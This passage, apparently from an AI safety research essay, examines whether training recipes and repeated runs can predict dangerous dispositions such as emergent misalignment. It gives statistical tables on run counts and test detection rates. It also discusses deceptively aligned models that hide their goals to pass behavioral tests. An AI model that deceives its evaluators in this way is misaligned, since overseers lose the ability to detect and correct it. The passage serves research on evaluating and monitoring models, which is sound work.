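Before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity on each test question and used it to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to that question would be. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions. They could help a developer decide what to test, because they show which questions are most likely to make a misaligned model misbehave. But every seed starts from the same model, so the forecast is the same for every run and cannot show which of two runs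 will become misaligned.

Warning signs measured during training have not reliably predicted dangerous dispositions either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked the size and direction of weight changes during fine-tuning, and neither reliably coincided with a change in behavior. The paper also found that misalignment depended heavily on apparently minor properties of the data. If that is right, a forecast from the recipe must account for details that a developer might not think worth recording.

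### How many repeated runs would be enough

If *n* runs all turn out clean, the highest rate *q* that is still compatible with this result at the 95% confidence level satisfies (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, so

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, this limit is about 3/*n*. The table gives the limit and the chance that at least one of *n* runs would produce a dangerous network if the true rate were 1 in 10 or 1 in 500.

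| Runs | Highest rate compatible with no cases | Chance of at least one case at 1 in 10 | Chance of at least one case at 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 19% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 2% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 96% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | more than 99.9% | 18% |
| 500 | 0.6% | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 1,497 | 0.2% | more than 99.9% | 95% |

Ten training runs without a behavior are still compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. If a behavior occurs once in 500 runs, it takes about 1,497 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 maze agents and found some outliers, including Agent-439, the only agent that preferred a white gem. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say that such experiments would be infeasible with frontier models.

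A developer needs far fewer runs to discover that a disposition varies a lot between runs than to discover a rare one. If half of all runs acquire the disposition, three runs have a 75% chance of showing both outcomes, and ten runs have a 99.8% chance. The premise that developers can't repeat a run often enough is therefore strong for rare outcomes but weak for common ones, unless developers can't do even three frontier runs.

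These calculations also assume that the developer's test detects every dangerous network. If it detects only a quarter of them, ten networks would all pass almost 6% of the time even if every one were dangerous, so ten clean runs can't rule out any rate of dangerous networks at the 95% level. A deceptively aligned model would try to pass the test, and if it usually succeeded, more runs would help little.

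### Smaller models and partial repeats

Developers can repeat smaller runs many times to see whether a change to the recipe makes a disposition more or less common, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. But a rate measured on small models may not hold for large ones. The insecure-code recipe had almost no effect on Schreiber and Goldstein's smallest models, so a developer who tested only those would have made the wrong forecast for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1,500 clean runs would only have made the developer more confident in it. The rate can also be higher in small models than in large ones. Some small Pythia models, for example, failed at copying tasks that every larger run solved.

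Zhao and colleagues' method of retraining a pretrained model with a new upper layer can be used to test the seed's effect in a model of realistic size. If the retrained copies acquire different dispositions, the seed can matter at that size. If they all acquire the same disposition, that may be because they share the same lower layers.

Repeating only the fine-tuning has a similar limit. Suppose half of all pretraining runs produce a model that always becomes misaligned after a certain fine-tuning, and the other half produce one that never does. Ten fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model would all give the same result, and the developer might conclude that the seed doesn't matter. That conclusion would be correct for further fine-tuning of that model but wrong for the next pretraining run. Repeated fine-tuning is therefore a good substitute when the question is what further training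 will do to an existing pretrained model.

### From the recipe to a particular network

Some recipes allow a forecast despite the randomness of seeds, because they push *q* close to 0 or 1. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, and agents that trained with the coin always in the same place consistently learned to go right. A developer who knows that a recipe has this effect can forecast the outcome without looking at the network.

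A recipe generally gives only a probability of a dangerous disposition, which the developer should update after examining the trained network. Suppose the recipe gives a 10% chance of a dangerous disposition, and a test wrongly flags 5% of harmless networks. The table shows how the test result changes the probability that the network is dangerous, depending on what share of dangerous networks the test detects.

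| Dangerous networks detected | Probability after an alarm | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 18% | 9.5% |

A clean result on the better test cuts the estimated risk to less than a quarter of the estimate based on the recipe alone, while the same result on the worse test barely lowers it. The worse test might resemble a behavioral test of a model that hides its goal.

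The weak conclusion therefore depends on a test that such a model can't easily pass. Hubinger suggests examining a network's internals early in training, before it understands its situation and has any reason to hide. An early check is informative only if the properties it finds tend to last, so this approach suits training with high path dependence. It also requires knowing when the network develops situational awareness, and Carlsmith warns that developers may not be able to tell.
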